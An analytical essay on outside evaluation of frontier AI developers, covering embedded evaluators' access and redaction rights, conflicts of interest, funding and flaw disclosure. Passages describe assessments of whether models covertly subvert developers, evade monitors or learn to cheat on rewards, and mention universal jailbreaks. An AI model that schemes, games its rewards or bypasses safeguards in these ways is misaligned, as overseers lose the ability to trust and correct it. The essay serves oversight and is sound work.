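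METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 resembles AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR API access to the model, including its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its account. Readers could learn a fair amount about the model from the account but little about the company, and OpenAI could have stopped its publication.

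### What the autumn agreements cover

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise of outside assessment. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

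| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Team and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Six people, who had started by 15 October |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review, after which Anthropic will consider wider access |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | At an early stage in October |
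| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model conduct | First phase of a longer programme |
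| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | First phase, with findings to follow as work proceeds |

METR's task at Anthropic is the broadest of these, since METR can comment on the company's conduct as well as its models' behavior. OpenAI's assessments are narrower but in some cases more precise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI systems, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Cotra found that definite, checkable claims like these were missing. Apollo could refute any of the four with a single good counterexample, but confirming them is much harder.

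METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI concerns one training run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample the model at different stages, along with records of the model's actions and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. A clean result would apply only to this run. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

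Time and staffing limit all of this work. Four months compares well with the six days that outside researchers had on site for their inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but it is still a small effort relative to what is being examined. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He argues that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services and he offers no data, but his point about workload is hard to dispute. A report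 by six people should therefore list what they did not have time to examine.

### Access to systems and staff

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on such risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share it, with internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on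 separate projects cannot see the team's material.

OpenAI announced that it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything substantive. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Apollo's published terms confirm the restrictions on its contact with staff.

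Critics said that OpenAI had broken Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" by setting these terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks evaluators learn about their blind spots from interviews. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor stopped working for a week during training, though its records may look normal. If she isn't on the approved list, the assessors will not think to ask her, and she can't tell them without her employer knowing that she wants to talk.

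OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of the programme as a set of focused technical assessments, for which an evaluator may not need to read everyone's messages, but it does not address the complaint that Altman promised something wider. Mowshowitz welcomes credible partners doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to permit, but says the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

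Access to staff is also of little use if employees are afraid to speak openly. OpenAI has dismissed three employees, two of whom link their dismissal to contact with evaluators, and OpenAI denies the connection. Whichever account is right, employees who have heard of the dispute may decide not to volunteer anything awkward. In October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff. These would reduce the fear, since a company cannot easily punish someone for a conversation if it does not know what was said. Employees do not have this protection if the company chooses the interviewees or sits in on the first contact.

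### Publishing and redaction

Shortly before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. It is now developing three tiers of access:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier.
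- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, and the evaluators can challenge its redactions in public.
- At the third, they have employee-like access with similar publication rights. METR is at this tier.

Anthropic has given Accenture less freedom than METR. It said that all its partnerships except METR's had more limited access and publication rights.

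Under METR's agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so without revealing what is missing. This is a large change from June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio's position shows that "embedded" or "independent" evaluators at the same company can have quite different rights. Readers of a favourable SecureBio review would need to remember that an unfavourable one might not have been published.

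Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One concerns the incentives in training, and the other covers tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will list questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

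Apollo also cannot publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some such rule is reasonable, because people misremember things and speculate in conversation. But if a researcher mentions that colleagues reran a test until the model passed, Apollo has to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing but can't tell whether it is trivial or alarming.

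Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may well make models safer, and it needs looser terms than independent assessment, but the public should not count it as independent assessment.

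### How the agreements compare with the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions in a letter on 18 September, before either company announced its terms. The signatories ask for five things: independent evaluators, a range of expertise and opinion, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as a developer's own highly privileged employees. Some signatories work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though all signed in a personal capacity. The conditions therefore partly reflect what evaluators want for themselves, and a developer could fairly dispute some of them. Readers can still use them to assess both companies' terms, though the signatories say the list is not comprehensive and cite AEF-1, a standard already in early use, as an example of codified terms.

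The signatories want evaluators to be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with the developer. METR comes close to meeting these terms at Anthropic. It takes no payment for its assessments, though it uses access and computing credits that developers supply. SecureBio does not have editorial control as long as it needs approval to publish. Accenture, a large consulting firm, would qualify only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic.

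Both companies have engaged several organisations, as the signatories want. At Anthropic, only METR has deep access, so a second opinion on most questions would come from an evaluator that had seen less. OpenAI's four assessors all concentrate on how models behave and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. None of the four specialises in biological weapons, although the signatories want evaluators spread across the priority areas of risk.

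The signatories accept redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's narrow categories fit this fairly well. OpenAI's right to seek removal of "confidential information" sounds wider, and the attestation rule restricts publication in a way the signatories' conditions do not provide for. The signatories also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, which would let them report a serious finding there while they are still disputing the public version with the company's lawyers.

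The signatories' definition of protection from retaliation covers lawsuits and loss of funding. It protects the evaluators, but employees who speak to them also need protection, which the five conditions do not mention. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that protection for employees is worth adding.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the access that the signatories ask for. The signatories would make exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, so they would not allow Anthropic to withhold model architecture. That exclusion seems minor for most questions METR might investigate, and the risk of a leak to a competitor is real. OpenAI's restrictions on staff matter more, since the signatories ask specifically for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees. On these terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 for the matters it has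 time to examine. OpenAI's assessments look closer to a thorough AAL-1, because they concern particular systems and depend more on what the company chooses to show.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already published one study based on deep access, which shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a company but may be able to pass on little of it. The study is separate from the embedding programme and began before it. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's own models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

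METR measured how fast an index of Anthropic's models' results on many tests, compiled by Anthropic, had risen before and after October 2025. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this against the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

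This estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

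Access to newer models that Anthropic had not released raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had already published alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he considers that argument untenable once the internal models are included.

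METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which no outsider could have had. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

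METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is of a kind that a company is unlikely to publish about itself.

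However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than it has under the October agreement. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

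Outsiders can check the arithmetic on released models and read the unredacted parts of METR's reasoning, but they cannot check its forecast of AI progress. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. This may be the most consequential judgment in the report, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers also cannot settle the disagreements within METR's team, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions, or choose between the several plausible interpretations that METR says much of the redacted evidence allows.

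Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would damage Anthropic commercially and give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. The safety argument is serious, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which passage.

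The narrower redaction rights in METR's newer agreement may not make much difference. Almost any definition of a trade secret covers information that would help a competitor build better models, and even the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would let a company withhold critical intellectual property. A developer could meet the signatories' condition on redactions and still remove most of the evidence.

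*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted reports. A board has its own interest in the company's reputation, so a regulator would be the better check where one has the staff to understand the material. Another remedy is to let a second organisation examine the same evidence under the same restrictions. It could report whether it reached the same conclusion, but could not publish the evidence.

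## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

The right to publish a critical report is of little use to an evaluator that has reasons not to write one. The developer usually picks the evaluator or agrees to give it access, then decides which model it may test, for how long and with what information. After the evaluator reports, the developer decides whether to invite it back for the next model. An evaluator that isn't invited back loses its best source of data and perhaps much of its income. It can lower that risk by leaving out an awkward test or describing a finding in milder words, without anyone offering a bribe or falsifying a result.

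People who have done this work describe pressure to stay on good terms with the developers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing windows and limited access. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. METR takes no payment for assessing risk, so access alone seems to be enough to create the pressure. Neither Chan nor Saurous gives an example of a softened finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

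Assessors can also have financial or career ties to a company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that an assessor may rely on one company for most of its contracts, hold shares in it or hope to work there later.

### Bond ratings and Enron

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business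 at stake.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

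### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the required measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of them.

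The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system at random and left 240 under the old one. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants had to use the one they got.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
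- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, when few of them were. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

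The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up once audit reports were honest. The regulator threatened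 closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The effect on auditors' honesty is much more robust. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a summary of the research.

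### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest, and two parts of the remedy would work well for them too. Someone other than the developer can choose the evaluator and fix a budget in advance that covers the cost of doing the work properly. An evaluator then gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor recommended considering a version of this in which state officials assign the evaluators.

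Choosing evaluators at random is less practical. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms could do much the same job. AI evaluators specialise, so whoever chooses them would have to match the evaluator to the risk. Frequent changes would also waste effort, because a new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

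Checking evaluators' work is much harder than checking pollution auditors' work. In Gujarat, a second technician could take the same sample at the same chimney or drain with the same equipment. To repeat a frontier evaluation, a second team needs specialists, a lot of computing power and the same version of a model that may not be public. Few people can do this, and only with the developer's permission. Axios reports that even then, researchers often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its cap. If two teams got different results, it might be unclear which was wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as tests move from single models to groups of agents. Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore not feasible for most frontier tests, because there is no trusted result to compare theirs with.

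There are partial substitutes. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. A second team could regrade the records of a test for much less than the cost of rerunning it. In a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An oversight body could similarly have a known fault planted in a test copy of a model. This would show whether the evaluator finds and reports faults of that kind, but not how it would handle a danger nobody had foreseen.

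Gujarat also required audits by law, and its regulator punished bad results. Plants that skipped an audit risked closure, although about 30% still didn't submit one in a given year. Frontier evaluation, by contrast, depends largely on the goodwill of a few companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Casper and his co-authors found no specific public response to most of the significant risks that evaluators reported. More honest reports may not make models safer if bad reports have no consequences.

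Requiring assessments by law also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. An evaluator whom the developer did not choose might get every document it is entitled to but no helpful hints from the developer's staff.

### Where the money could come from

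The Gujarat researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so their experiment does not show who should fund one. A pool for AI evaluation has five main possible sources of money, and each gives someone a way to put pressure on the evaluators.

**Payment by the developer** puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and the money is readily available. But the developer can then withhold the next contract as well as access to its models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about their models) and finds that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate those models. A large commercial evaluator such as Accenture could survive the loss of one AI client more easily than a small non-profit. Size offers only limited reassurance, though, since Arthur Andersen was one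 of the largest accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Philanthropic donors fund METR, which received about $17 million through a collaborative funding initiative in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, a developer that gives METR access to its models and free use of them could withdraw both.

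Donors can also influence which risks evaluators study. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that funding for evaluations comes from a small set of recurring sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. Donors who fear catastrophe have little reason to want a lenient report on catastrophic risk, but they may be less interested in paying for tests of discrimination or harm to mental health.

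Refusing the developers' money also doesn't remove evaluators' personal ties to them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the independence rules for accountants applied. No funding model can remove such ties, but a body that chose the evaluators could take them into account.

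**A pooled industry fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and assessors would have to stop working on a company after a set period. A single developer could no longer punish an assessor by withholding its fee, but the companies could still exert pressure together by influencing the fund's rules or, if it were voluntary, by leaving it. Siegel-Singh favours a pool that includes government money, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

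A smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, already exists. Developers and philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has paid for evaluation work by SecureBio and others, but it gives research grants and does not assign evaluators to companies.

A compulsory levy on developers would fund evaluators without taxpayers' money, and developers could not threaten to withdraw their funding. Companies could still exert political pressure by lobbying over the rate and over who distributes the money. California's panel recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to a public computing project. That would make each audit more expensive, so a developer with a choice might buy fewer. A levy on revenue or computing power would not add to the price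 of an audit.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, much as they fund measurement standards. Everyone benefits from reliable tests, including those who don't pay for them, so private buyers tend to fund too few. The paper recommends public institutes that are legally protected from interference by the companies they evaluate. Politicians could still cut the institutes' budgets or steer them away from awkward questions. A government that counts on AI companies for economic growth might want favourable results almost as much as the companies do.

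A levy that an independent body distributes comes closest to the Gujarat system, because the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. But unless the law also gave the assigned evaluator a right to enter, the developer would still control access and could accept the evaluator but show it very little.

### Is the sector large enough?

The organisations that would receive this money are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes an industry worth trillions of dollars that now relies on a handful of groups, mostly non-profits. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In January 2026, every specialist organisation that *Frontier AI Auditing* identified was in the United States or Britain. The developers themselves carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations mapped in *Who Funds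 Frontier AI Evaluations?*.

METR's recent fundraising of $71 million is large for a non-profit but modest compared with what large companies pay for ordinary audits. Koivula and Tlaie consider $10 million to $50 million comparable to the average audit bill of a large American company. METR's funds would cover only a few such bills, and it plans to use them for capability tests, risk assessments, studies of monitoring and incident investigations across several developers.

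Some of the work is also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the commercial evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Researchers are even scarcer than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to meaningfully check even Anthropic alone. Barnes and Gyges disagree about METR's value, but what they both say supports the claim that the sector is too small for what politicians and companies now expect of it.

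How serious the shortage is depends on the task. A few expert teams can examine the most dangerous abilities of a few developers' models if they have enough time, but they cannot also examine every important use of those models. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that independent verification should cover businesses that use AI as well as developers, and that a finding about one setting should not automatically apply to another. For example, a model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. If so, the sector would have to grow many times over and include specialists in fields such as employment and medicine as well as AI.

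One advantage of a small sector is that developers have fewer evaluators to shop among, and a well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can encourage honest audits for this reason, but add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

Rapid growth could also weaken independence, because many people with the right skills work at the companies under evaluation. METR's staff already include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie note that such recruits may hold shares in their old employer that they cannot sell for some time. Rejecting them all would make the shortage worse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the conditions evaluators have proposed for themselves include rules on recusal. Under such rules, a former Anthropic engineer could work on OpenAI's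 models until she has sold her Anthropic shares. Recusal is easier to arrange in an organisation of two hundred people than in one of twenty.

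## What can academic and independent researchers add?

There are few specialist evaluators, but anyone with an account can test a model after its release. Academics, security researchers and journalists do this without asking the developer, so they choose their own questions. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, tested face recognition without being commissioned to. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people in dozens of languages, and he doubted that any company's test team could speak all those languages fluently. A doctor or lawyer who uses a model at work may also notice mistakes that a security specialist would miss.

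Independent researchers also have more freedom to publish than evaluators under contract. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, OpenAI said that evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish without its approval. It said that results from tests before release are covered by a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval before publication.

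Outside researchers sometimes find serious vulnerabilities. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The research combined simple techniques that anyone can look up, so attackers could probably find such jailbreaks too.

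### What limits independent research

A researcher with an ordinary account can show that a safeguard failed, but often can't show why. She lacks the employee-level access that some embedded evaluators have, and she starts testing after release, when the public is already exposed.

Computing costs also limit academic and independent researchers. To show that a fault is more than a fluke, they have to repeat the test many times on each model, and each repetition is more expensive when an agent has to complete a long task. Some developers help selected outsiders with these costs. Anthropic gives participants in its biology programme free access to a model for testing, and OpenAI offers its assessors credits. Researchers with a question that no company has asked may have to find the money themselves.

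She may also break the developer's rules by doing the research. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) points out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

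Researchers often cannot tell what AI companies allow. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* (2026) describes a security researcher called log4j, who said OpenAI had closed his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". He had been writing about taking control of his own television, and he denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but other researchers cannot learn from the case what to avoid.

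In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. But companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and research into bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

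Governments can also cut off access. When the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, warning that the restriction weakened cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

### Flaw reports, safe harbour and a coordination centre

Even a researcher who feels safe reporting a flaw may not know whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop described on the blog Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software testers have rules for disclosing vulnerabilities but his own process for AI was improvised. Longpre said in his talk that people who find flaws tend to keep quiet, email one company or post on social media. A fault in a model's API also affects every company that builds on that API.

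*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, proposes that researchers file standard flaw reports, developers run programmes to receive them, and a central body pass each report to everyone it concerns.

A flaw report identifies the system and the time of the test. It describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates, with tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher should also report how often it appears, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An alarming answer that appears once in 10,000 tries calls for a different response than one that appears once in three.

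Each developer would publish rules of engagement that set out what testers may do. Google and Meta, for example, already tell testers to use their own accounts or test accounts, so that nobody gains access to a stranger's data. In return, the developer would offer a safe harbour, a promise to take no legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken the rules. The developer would also accept anonymous reports, keep in touch with the researcher while it fixed the fault, and pay rewards for safety faults as well as security ones. The promise should also cover account closures, because losing access, like a lawsuit, can end a project.

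The third part, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would handle flaws that transfer between models. Similar models often have the same weaknesses, so a technique that defeats one may defeat several. The centre would send each report to the affected developers, data suppliers, hosting platforms, app makers and government agencies. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public.

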